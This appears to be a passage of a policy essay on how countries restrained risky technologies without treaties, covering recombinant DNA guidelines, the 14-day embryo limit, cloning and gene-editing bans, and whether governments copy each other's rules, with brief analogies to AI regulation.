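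Countries had a good deal of central advice but no treaty. When the European Commission proposed a binding directive, the Foundation replied that national rules were already similar enough and that no single set would suit every country's politics. In 1982 the European Community settled for a recommendation that its members have scientists notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

### How the rules held

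The field was small. According to Russell's figures for 1980, the United States had 50 laboratories doing this research, Britain had 45, Japan had 35, and most other countries had fewer than 20. Australia relied on voluntary compliance because its scientists were few and easy to identify, so colleagues could put pressure on anyone who ignored the rules. In France, the biologist Philippe Kourilsky contacted the ten or so other people likely to want to do such experiments, and together they asked the government for controls.

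Public funders did most of the enforcing. A scientist who wanted a grant described the planned experiment, a committee decided what containment it needed, and the funder could refuse or withdraw the money if the laboratory didn't comply. This worked in countries with very different laws because biologists nearly everywhere depended on public grants. Funders could also act quickly. Kourilsky applied for a grant in June 1974, a month before Berg's letter appeared. After the letter, the French research agency awarded it but told him not to use the money for gene splicing. Canada's medical research council accepted responsibility for providing the safety equipment its rules required, which removed one reason to cheat. A few countries, mostly communist ones, used the law instead. Soviet inspectors could stop an experiment, and Czechoslovakia could fine violators.

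Journals played a smaller role, spreading the call for a moratorium to scientists around the world within days. An EMBO committee later recommended that papers report the containment used. Such reports could have let readers notice a breach, but only after the experiment was over.

The containment levels were easy for other countries to adopt. A laboratory in Budapest could follow the instructions for a P3 room as well as one in Boston, and inspectors could check the room by looking at it. Biologists could also continue their research, since nearly every experiment was allowed at some level. Europe's shared laboratory in Heidelberg built a separate containment building for countries without the most secure facilities. Builders finished it in November 1977, and P3 experiments began there at the start of 1979, but by November 1980 nobody had asked to use it at the P4 level.

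### Companies, breaches and havens

The American rules had a large gap because they did not cover private research. Officials met about thirty industry representatives before the guidelines came out, but the companies hesitated to promise compliance because they wanted to protect trade secrets, according to *History of the Recombinant DNA Debate*, published in 1981 by the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to cover private research, but they failed, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because the research had begun to look safer. The NIH then invited companies to register their projects voluntarily.

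Most companies seem to have complied. Grace reports that they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to avoid trouble. Yi mentions that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules in a race to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. Yi thinks such races give little reason to believe that the rules effectively controlled the technology. Russell records that an American scientist also violated the NIH guidelines by treating patients in Israel and Italy, although the guidelines were meant to apply to American institutions' work abroad.

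Strict rules also pushed some work elsewhere. The Dutch government was so cautious for several years that nearly all Dutch researchers either used DNA that others had prepared or worked in foreign laboratories. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that banned P4 experiments and applied the NIH guidelines to everyone. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delay, took important experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. He was still subject to rules there because Britain had its own committee. Moving research abroad is much less dangerous when the destination has similar controls.

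Companies also chose to locate in Cambridge, where recombinant DNA research was regulated. In California, the biotechnology firm Cetus opened its laboratories in a neighbouring town to avoid regulation. When that town passed rules too, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them. But around Boston, firms found it risky to settle in a town without rules. The Genetics Institute tried to open in Somerville, which had none, and faced 200 worried residents and talk of a complete ban. It eventually moved to Cambridge. Biogen had already gone there, and helped the city revive its ordinance after officials accidentally repealed it. The firm wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building, it cared more about predictable rules than lenient ones. By 2024, about ninety communities in the area had similar ordinances.

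This is close to the "crop of local regulation" that Grace imagined, and it goes against the usual expectation that firms will move to wherever regulation is weakest. However, the rules Biogen accepted let it do everything it wanted, and a company would probably be less happy with a predictable rule that banned its main product.

### Relaxing the rules

Evidence that the risk was low began to arrive in 1977. Experiments convinced the microbiologist Roy Curtiss that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no danger to people. A group of infectious disease experts reached a similar view that June, and other researchers found that distantly related organisms sometimes exchange DNA in nature. In January 1978 American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus, and usually less risky. EMBO sponsored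 a direct test with polyoma, a virus that infects mice. Scientists put its DNA into recombinant molecules and found in 1980 that none was as infective as the viral DNA alone.

The NIH loosened its guidelines in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. Australia relaxed its own in line with the American and British ones, and France, Switzerland and West Germany also eased theirs, though not all at exactly the same time. France moved early, and its control commission approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory when the United States still required the stricter P4 for such work. Dutch rules were probably the toughest in the world as late as 1981, which annoyed Dutch industry.

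Competition clearly helped drive these changes. Tooze went to the NIH's public hearing in December 1977 to argue for looser rules, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules still blocked. EMBO's committee then urged European governments to match each American relaxation, because stricter rules would put their biologists "at a disadvantage". Russell found that countries' guidelines became more alike, but often only because the stricter countries loosened theirs.

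In this case, the evidence justified the lower standards, but the pressure for them came first. In February 1976, before the NIH had published its guidelines and years before the polyoma test was finished, EMBO's committee decided that the guidelines should be the upper limit of strictness. Weissmann wrote to the NIH that the limited evidence did not warrant anything tighter. If the experiments had found a serious hazard, governments would have had to tighten their rules against the wishes of the scientists advising them.

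### A narrow question and a small danger

In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) called the result "a remarkable success story". Others think the scientists succeeded mainly in keeping control. Asilomar's organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, a subject that limits on embryo research later addressed. They invited mostly biologists who stood to gain if the work continued, many of whom wanted to write rules before Congress did. They also declined to publish a dissenting working group's view at length. A commentary that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2025 argues that this kind of self-regulation secured scientists' independence for a while but eventually bred distrust.

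Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore have replied that the meeting worked because it stuck to scientific questions. That focus may have made agreement more likely, but the participants were not neutral judges of the science. Berg, Singer and James Watson all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. A different group might have decided as Cambridge's review board did. Its members were residents, among them clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, and they asked for more safeguards than the NIH did but still let most of the research go ahead.

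A more serious problem with using this case as a precedent is that the danger turned out to be close to zero, so nobody learned whether the rules would have contained a dangerous organism. In Grace's example, organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. Those precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed.

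Laboratories also had little reason to break the rules. Almost every experiment could proceed with precautions, so a laboratory that cheated saved some time and money but didn't gain a prize that honest laboratories had to give up. The scientists might not have accepted a long ban, since some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science at all. When the prize was larger, in the race for insulin, at least one group broke the rules.

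Grace noted in 2015 that eminent biologists had led the effort to control gene splicing, whereas AI researchers rarely led action on the risks of AI. The hazards that worried biologists were also immediate, since anyone with the right equipment could already make the organisms. The astronomer Martin Rees told her he suspected that even biologists would find such a voluntary agreement harder today, because their field is larger and has more money in it.

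## Human embryos: cloning, gene editing and the 14-day limit

Biologists accepted the recombinant DNA guidelines partly because they could still do nearly every experiment. They have to give up more under the rules on human embryos. Many countries forbid scientists to grow an embryo in the laboratory for longer than 14 days, to clone a person, or to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose genes they have edited.

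Grace lists cloning and the genetic modification of people among the valuable technologies that the world has held back from. She writes that genetic modification is "barely pursued across different countries", although they never explicitly agreed to hold back and any of them could gain a competitive edge from it. She is mostly right about the lack of coordination, since treaties bound only a minority of the countries with such rules. Her claim about a competitive edge is more doubtful, and it matters a lot, because if countries had little to gain, their restraint is poor evidence that they would give up something they badly want.

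### Why fourteen days

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a dish. The technique also gave scientists living human embryos to experiment on. In 1979 an American government board proposed that such experiments should stop at the 14th day of development, but the United States never made the limit law. The limit became influential mainly through a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984.

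*The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) describes how the Warnock committee chose 14 days. One member, the biologist Anne McLaren, taught the others embryology. At about two weeks, a faint line called the primitive streak appears on the embryo, the first visible sign of an organised body. Until then, the embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard as one individual, and it has no nerve tissue with which to feel pain. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists instead suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and the Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has finished attaching itself to the womb. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

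The committee wanted a compromise that would let some research proceed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy institute, points out that the committee did not think an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

Warnock later explained why the committee preferred a number of days to a stage of development. If the law had told scientists to stop at a certain stage, anyone accused of breaking it could have replied that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and a court would have needed experts to settle each case. "But everyone can count up to 14," Warnock (2017) wrote, and an inspector can check a laboratory's records. She admitted that the number could have been slightly different. In an interview that BioEdge excerpted, she said the law would never have got through Parliament without it.

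The 14-day limit took six years to become law. In 1985 the politician Enoch Powell backed a bill that would have made all embryo research a crime, and Parliament did not pass the 14-day law until 1990. In the meantime the Medical Research Council, which funds British biomedical science, set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the limit. Scientists respected it, and several scholars think this helped the law pass.

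### How the limit spread

No international code covers embryo research. Matthews and Gallego Marquez compared the policies of 21 of the countries that spend most on research and development.

| Policy on embryo research | Countries |
|---|---|
| Limit of 14 days, or the primitive streak | Australia, Canada, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
| 14 days by guideline or custom only | China, France, India, Israel, United States |
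| Limit of 7 days | Switzerland |
| No limit | Brazil |
| Complete ban | Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey |

Outside this group, the pattern is similar. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country whose rules specifically permit embryo research uses some version of the limit.

Fourteen of 21 countries set the limit at 14 days or very close to it. Most of them must have copied it from others, because other limits were plausible. The British committee heard arguments for 17 days and for the end of implantation, and Switzerland settled on 7 days. But some scholars see Italy's ban on all embryo research as a reaction against how much the British law allowed.

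Britain set up a special authority to license each project and inspect laboratories, but Matthews and Gallego Marquez note that the countries that adopted its 14-day limit did not create a similar agency. Their table also slightly overstates how widely the limit was adopted, because it lists Israel under the 14-day guideline although Israel's stem cell guidelines do not specify a day. In countries without a specified day, scientists seem to follow the recommendations of their main professional body, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR).

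Even a limit stated in days needs some interpretation. Canada's law doesn't count time when an embryo's development is suspended, as when a clinic freezes it. South Korea and Taiwan set the limit at the appearance of the primitive streak instead of a fixed day, so researchers there might get slightly longer with an embryo that develops slowly, which is the complication Warnock wanted to avoid.

### The limit before and after 2016

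For most of its history, the 14-day limit prohibited something nobody could do. Before 2016, Warnock wrote, no one had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and most survived for three to five. A government could therefore adopt the rule without stopping any work its scientists were able to do.

Then two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew embryos for almost two weeks. Both ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, but *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that the American team stopped out of respect for an international norm. This is the best evidence in the field that a shared rule can restrain people who would gain by breaking it, even when no law binds them.

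However, scientists began to question the limit in the same year that it first restricted their work. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, called it a "shining example" of policy that works across countries, but asked where a new limit should be set. In 2021 the ISSCR removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion and said that specialist reviewers could consider proposals wherever the public and the law supported such work. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator did the same in 2024.

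Supporters of a 28-day limit want to study a period of development that scientists have barely seen, and hope to learn more about miscarriage and developmental defects. They can also cite a 2021 British study of rare embryonic material from 16 to 19 days after fertilisation, which found that nerve tissue had not yet started to form, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*. That finding weakens one of the original reasons for stopping at 14 days. Opponents reply that the current limit has political legitimacy, which a new one would lack until society had discussed it.

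Warnock accepted that scientists could learn a surprising amount from even two or three more days, but she wanted to keep the limit for the time being. Critics had always predicted that scientists would ignore it as soon as it became inconvenient, and she feared that proving them right would endanger everything researchers had won since 1990.

The ISSCR's change mattered more in the United States than in Britain, where keeping an embryo past 14 days was still a crime. The American limit was only a guideline, and the society had loosened one of the few rules that applied there. Countries that depend on the same professional norm can all lose it at once, which is less likely when each has its own statute. Some scientists in countries that had borrowed the rule also welcomed the change, including Peng, Lv and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who wrote *A framework for the responsible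 reform of the 14-day rule* (2022).

New methods can also make a numerical limit harder to apply. Scientists now build models of embryos from stem cells, without fertilising an egg, so the 14-day limit has no day of fertilisation to count from. In 2021 the ISSCR recommended that models imitating the whole embryo go through a review like the one for real embryos, as *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* explains. Limits on training compute have a similar weakness when developers find ways to make an AI model more capable without more training compute.

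### Cloning bans

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of one of the animal's body cells. In reproductive cloning, they let the resulting embryo grow into a baby with nearly the same genes as the original animal. Research cloning starts the same way but stops at an early embryo, from which scientists take stem cells. The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in Scotland in February 1997, convinced many people that somebody would soon try to clone a human.

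Some countries banned human cloning before Dolly the sheep was born. Germany, for example, made it a crime in its embryo protection law of 1990. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against cloning people for signature in January 1998, and it took effect in 2001. Neither Germany nor Britain joined it. Israel passed a ban in 1999, Japan in 2000, Britain in 2001, Australia in 2002 and Canada in 2004. China's health ministry prohibited reproductive cloning in 2003.

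The United Nations was the last to act. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government wanted to defend reproductive cloning, but the United States and many Catholic countries wanted the treaty to forbid research cloning as well, and Britain, China, Japan and others refused. After more than three years the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. Britain, China and South Korea voted against it, although all three already prohibited reproductive cloning.

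The failure at the UN supports Grace's argument. Negotiators tied a ban on reproductive cloning, which governments agreed on, to the dispute over research cloning, and got no treaty. Separate national laws let governments ban reproductive cloning while differing on research cloning.

A commonly cited count from 2018 found that about 70 countries had banned human cloning. About two dozen countries have ratified the European protocol, so at least about 45 of those with bans were under no treaty obligation to have one. The declaration is not binding, and it cannot have caused the bans that came before it. It is harder to rule out that the European protocol influenced countries outside it, since their legislators may have read it. Legislators had also all heard about Dolly, so the countries certainly did not all arrive at their bans independently.

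Clonaid, a company belonging to a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence, and nobody has since shown that a cloned person exists. In *The World Forager Elite*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson recalls that many people had expected China to defy the consensus, but it did not. He offers this as an example of regulators around the world copying one another.

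Countries copying each other's laws probably doesn't explain why there are no known human clones, though, because the United States has never passed a federal ban. Some states ban cloning, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it would have to approve any attempt. But the United States has the largest research budget in the world, and no clinic is known to have used the gap in its law in almost thirty years. Cloning also has a low success rate. When scientists in Shanghai cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they got two healthy babies from 21 surrogate mothers, and few people would accept those odds for a child.

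### Gene editing and national laws

CRISPR, a tool that became available in 2012, lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen place and change it. Doctors already use it to treat patients by editing cells in the blood or liver, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. In heritable genome editing, someone edits an embryo and starts a pregnancy with it, and the resulting child can pass the changes on.

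In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues looked for relevant policies in 106 countries and found them in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of them allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Countries agreed less about editing embryos purely for laboratory research, which 23 prohibited and 11 explicitly permitted. Most of the 96 had no specific policy on it.

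The survey counted treaties and guidelines as well as laws. The relevant treaty is the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, which forbids any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, cites it as evidence of a broad Western consensus. By 2020, 29 countries had ratified it, so at least 46 of the 75 prohibitions must have come from somewhere else.

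However, a prohibition in a guideline may carry no penalty, and the survey found no prohibition in 31 of the 106 countries. In *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019) described the rules as "complicated and diverse" and noted concerns that clinics might use gaps between them to start work.

Two countries have since become stricter. South Africa's national ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 research guidelines, but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The council says the guidelines never authorised such editing as therapy. In a public consultation now under way, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar has argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should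 cover heritable editing. Wits University reports that no country's law yet explicitly permits it.

Japan passed a law in July 2026 that makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Basic research remains legal, but scientists must send the government their plans and wait 60 days before they begin, and the government can order changes or a halt. The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells.

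The United States has a much weaker restriction. For about a decade, Congress's yearly spending bills have included a clause that stops the FDA from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. This in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but only as long as Congress keeps renewing the clause.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018, news broke that a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, had edited the embryos of twin girls. In 2003, China's health ministry had already prohibited fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of embryos for reproduction. But these were administrative rules, and criminal law did not specifically cover editing.

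The project recruited couples in which the man had HIV. It aimed to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter a cell, so that the children would resist infection. The children had little need for this protection, because clinics could already wash sperm to prevent fathers from passing on the virus. Wits University notes that there is no proof the editing protected anyone.

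A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* uncovered the project by finding its entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and published the story on 25 November, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. The Associated Press reported the twins' birth the next day, and the scientist posted his own announcement on YouTube. Several foreign scientists had heard about his plans. Some tried to talk him out of them, but none alerted the public in time.

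Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. It convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because editing embryos was not itself a crime, and found that they had forged an ethics approval. In 2021 an amendment to China's criminal code made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Official ethical guidelines in 2024 again ruled out clinical use.

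Hanson's observation about cloning therefore holds for editing too, although China did not simply follow a consensus in advance. It had a weak rule, and after someone broke it in public, the government enforced it harshly and strengthened it. The embarrassment probably helped, and a secret breach that hurt nobody's reputation might have had a different result.

The summit's organisers gave a more mixed response than the headlines suggested. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they said the risks were still too great to permit clinical trials, but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. Other leading scientists called for a moratorium a few months later. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, had already counted 61 ethics statements on the subject in about three years. Much of the profession's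 opposition rests on the view that the technique isn't ready yet, and a norm with that basis weakens as the technique improves. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organise three international summits on genome editing, told Undark in *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that the technology isn't ready but is "definitely getting there".

### Companies in search of permission

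In 2025 several American startups announced that they wanted to edit embryos, and some discussed doing it abroad. Their plans are a fairly direct test of whether work banned in many countries simply moves to the others.

Bootstrap Bio, a California company, considered working in Honduras. In *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, cites a Bloomberg report that the company might start pregnancies there in 2026 or 2027, partly to avoid American rules. On a podcast, a co-founder discussed the more modest step of running trials on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose rules for clinical studies. The company closed in late 2025.

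Preventive has considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Undark. The Emirates are one of the five countries whose prohibition had exceptions in the 2020 survey. The company, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether editing can be safe enough to prevent serious disease.

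Cathy Tie told Michigan Public (2025) that her new company, later called Manhattan Genomics, wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". It lobbied to change the clause in the American spending bills instead of leaving the country. After it shut down over a conflict between its founders, Tie started Origin Genomics, which promises to operate only in the United States. In September 2026, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its technique on cells in New York.

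At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in another country within 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. The gap between the two estimates is roughly how much safety work a company could skip in a permissive country.

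By the autumn of 2026 none of these companies had announced a pregnancy, but the reasons give little hope that similar laws will close off havens. No government stopped them at the border. The two startups that failed blamed money and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, and the technique remains unreliable.

An older case shows that one willing clinic is enough to get around a country's rules by moving a procedure abroad. In 2015 a New York fertility doctor used an egg donor's mitochondria to help a couple avoid passing on a fatal disease. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and they carry a little DNA of their own. American regulators had not approved the technique, so his team transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were no rules.

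Companies may find it harder to escape restrictions by moving abroad when the restrictions are attached to the technology itself. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses several versions of CRISPR, including newer ones that make fewer unintended changes, and its written licences forbid using them for heritable modification. This ban applies wherever the licensee works, although a company that ignored patents could still break it.

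In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards backed by "credible international oversight" before heritable gene editing moves towards clinics (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). Scientists had already reported in June that they had edited human embryos at the one-cell stage. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes researchers' fear of what might follow.

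### Why almost everyone has held back

Shared moral aversion probably explains much of the political support for bans on cloning, but it explains limits on gene editing less well. In a 2020 Pew survey that Undark discusses, majorities in all 20 countries approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth. Yet majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers depend heavily on the question. The 14-day limit has even less visible public feeling behind it. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* found that 38 percent of the public accepted growing embryos for longer, 19 percent objected and 43 percent could not judge. Among researchers, 46 percent accepted it.

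Fear of disgrace is a more plausible explanation for scientists' behaviour. It is the most likely reason the American team stopped in 2016, since a biologist who ignored the limit would have risked losing grants, colleagues and access to journals. But it did not stop He Jiankui. He may have expected admiration, and the scientists who kept his secret did nothing to make disgrace more likely. Fear of disgrace also depends on whose opinion a person values. At the Berkeley meeting, people who want to edit embryos could meet investors and an audience who regarded them as pioneers. Berry said that almost everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby.

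The small benefit of editing embryos explains more of the record than either of the other explanations. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for example, each embryo has a 75 percent chance of being free of the disease. Editing has an advantage over testing only when every embryo would inherit the disorder. A 2019 analysis of 19 such disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. In sub-Saharan Africa, there are perhaps thousands of couples whose children would all have sickle cell disease, but investors are not aiming to sell to them.

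Investors are more interested in intelligence, height and long life. Berry told the meeting that there was "not really any benefit" in using editing against disease. But many genes each affect intelligence slightly, and nobody knows which combination to change. Scientists also cannot fully check an edit, because it may reach only some of an embryo's cells and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Even if the editing worked, a country would wait about twenty years for the first edited adults.

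So Grace's remark that genetic modification would make countries more competitive describes a technology that does not exist yet. In her arms race game, a state that builds alone takes 10 points from its rival. If it could take almost nothing, a state would just lose 1 point by building. Neither state would then build, however great or small the danger, and neither would need to trust the other. Reproductive cloning and embryo editing have looked much more like this than like an arms race.

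Changes over time support the same explanation. The 14-day limit went almost unchallenged for 32 years and came under pressure as soon as scientists could exceed it. Companies looked for permissive countries once newer versions of CRISPR made editing seem feasible. Hanson's idea of copying helps explain why so many laws set the same limit, but it explains less about why scientists obeyed it for three decades, a period when their embryos rarely lived beyond day five.

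The years since 2016 are therefore stronger evidence than the three decades before. They show that a clear limit and professional pressure can restrain researchers for a while when the temptation to break the limit is moderate, even where breaking it is legal. But this evidence comes from a field that can tolerate an occasional breach. When He Jiankui broke the rules, he directly harmed a few children and their families, and China had time to change its law before anyone tried again.

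## Nuclear power and lockdowns: do governments copy one another?

Embryo research gave countries little reason to depart from the rules others followed. Nuclear power, which makes electricity without coal, oil or gas, should have given them more reason to do so. In a 2020 post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson discussed *Where's My Flying Car?*, a book that blames American attitudes and regulation for killing off nuclear power and holding back aviation. He then asked why so few countries seemed to take advantage of one another's restrictions. Dozens of other countries compete with one another, so if one gives up a useful technology, the others should want it even more.

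### A consensus among elites

Hanson argues that influential people around the world talk to one another until they agree, and officials everywhere then come under pressure to follow. Regulators give in because a failure brings them far more blame if they acted differently from everyone else. Suppose a regulator approves a type of reactor that no other country allows. If it leaks, she can't defend herself by pointing to other countries that made the same choice. If she refuses it, as her colleagues abroad have done, few people will blame her for the loss of the electricity it would have produced.

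He compares this to how he thinks bands of foragers settled disputes. They gossiped about a problem until they reached a consensus, and then everyone went along because anyone who didn't would lose status. Nobody was formally in charge, though some people had much more influence than others. He dislikes this way of reaching agreement, but it is close to what Grace hopes for.

Hanson has examples besides cloning. He says nearly every country copied a bad American decision to nationalise the radio spectrum instead of treating it as property. Most also block public prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He rejects the explanation that regulators are choosing the best policy, because many of these policies look wrong to him and because regulators sometimes all change their minds at once without strong new evidence. If he is right, policy should vary much more over time than from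 place to place.

He later added the economist John Nye's point that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, so they write the first rules. When other countries catch up, their cautious regulators are reluctant to defy standards that are already widespread. This could matter a great deal for AI, but later adopters could copy lax rules as easily as strict ones.

Readers of Overcoming Bias offered simpler explanations. One suggested that regulators in any industry drift towards best practice, as people in a small trade tend to. Another thought disasters matter more than elites, because after a plane crash the victims' families and their lawyers demand that it never happen again, and politicians respond. A third pointed out that the rest of the world had not copied Iran's legal market in kidneys or China's one-child policy.

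### The lockdowns of spring 2020

Hanson's most dramatic example was only months old when he wrote. By his account, health authorities around the world were talking in February 2020 about treating the new coronavirus like other recent viruses. Then elites discussed it, suddenly agreed that this virus was different, and most of the world adopted the same policies.

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether governments had copied one another. The study followed 36 OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March and recorded when each closed schools, closed workplaces, cancelled public events, restricted domestic movement or ran a public information campaign. Four of these five measures reached about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, although the countries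 differed widely in the age of their populations, the state of their hospitals and how far the virus had spread.

The researchers then estimated what made a country more likely to adopt a measure on any given day. Each earlier adoption in the same region raised the rate of adoption by about 32%. The effect compounds in their model, so a country with five neighbours that had already acted would act at about four times the rate of a country with none. A country's own deaths were a poor predictor of adoption, and using confirmed cases instead did not change the main results. Each extra hospital bed per thousand people lowered the rate by about 30%. Densely populated countries adopted measures faster. More democratic countries adopted them more slowly but were more sensitive to what their neighbours did.

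This is good evidence that governments watched one another, but weaker evidence that they copied blindly, because an outbreak next door is also a warning about what is coming. A minister who saw Italian hospitals fill up in early March had reason to act before many people at home had died, and domestic death counts would not capture that reason. Sebhatu and colleagues controlled for several such possibilities, including the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, but they leave it to later research to determine how much was learning and how much was emulation.

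They do cite a motive much like Hanson's. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had written that each country's measures pressured others to do the same "under fear of being accused of negligence". Bans on public events were also among the most common measures, although an influential report from Imperial College London, published on 16 March, suggested that they would do relatively little to reduce deaths.

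The regional pattern fits Hanson's theory less well. If one worldwide elite had set the policy, a distant country's lockdown should have influenced a government about as much as a neighbor's. When the researchers counted adoptions across the whole OECD instead of the region, they found a similar but weaker effect.

### Sweden and the limits of copying

Sweden was the best-known exception. Sebhatu and colleagues plot when countries adopted four measures, and Sweden appears as an adopter of only one. The government relied mainly on advice and kept schools open for younger children, while Norway, Denmark and Finland closed theirs. Swedish officials faced the kind of criticism Hanson describes, both at home and from abroad, but mostly kept to their policy for months.

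Relative to its population, Sweden had several times as many deaths from the virus in 2020 as Norway or Finland, but fewer than Britain, Italy or Spain, which had all locked down. A Swedish commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that relying on voluntary measures had been broadly right but that the government should have done more in the first weeks. These results did not clearly support either side of the argument, but the world learned something from Sweden that it could not have learned if Sweden had done the same as everyone else.

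One reader of Hanson's post noticed that a country like Sweden affects others even when the borders are closed, because dissenters in those countries can cite its example. The same could happen with AI. If one respected country allowed research that others banned and nothing went wrong for a few years, companies elsewhere would ask why they had to stop.

By copying one another, dozens of governments imposed severe and expensive rules within weeks and without negotiating, something a treaty could hardly have matched. But the same rules had different effects in different places. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, studied the first wave in 40 countries and found that measures worked better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland, for example, than in Singapore, South Africa and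 France. Sebhatu and colleagues suspect that some countries locked down too early for their circumstances, which would have cost them money and used up the public's patience. They also expect governments to follow one another when lifting restrictions.

Lockdowns are also an easier case than AI because a government that closed its schools expected to protect its own people whatever its neighbours did. It therefore had no reason to take advantage of a neighbour's restraint. Norway could limit the harm from Sweden's policy by restricting travel. A country that stops dangerous AI research gets much less protection if a rival continues.

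### Five countries with nuclear power

Nuclear power is a harder test of Hanson's theory, because countries have had fifty years to take advantage of one another's restrictions. The table compares five countries, using figures mainly from GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), a survey by a German nuclear safety organisation, and from *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*, which counts reactors under construction.

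| Country | Share of electricity | Recent building | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.8% (2024) | Two reactors, finished in 2023 and 2024 | Extend the life of old reactors, reopen some closed ones |
| France | 66.8% (2024) | One reactor, finished in 2024 | Build six more, with eight others in a draft law |
| Germany | None | None | Closed its last three reactors in April 2023 |
| South Korea | About 30% | Three under construction in January 2026 | Build at home and abroad |
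| China | About 5% | 36 under construction in January 2026 | Nearly double its capacity by 2030 |

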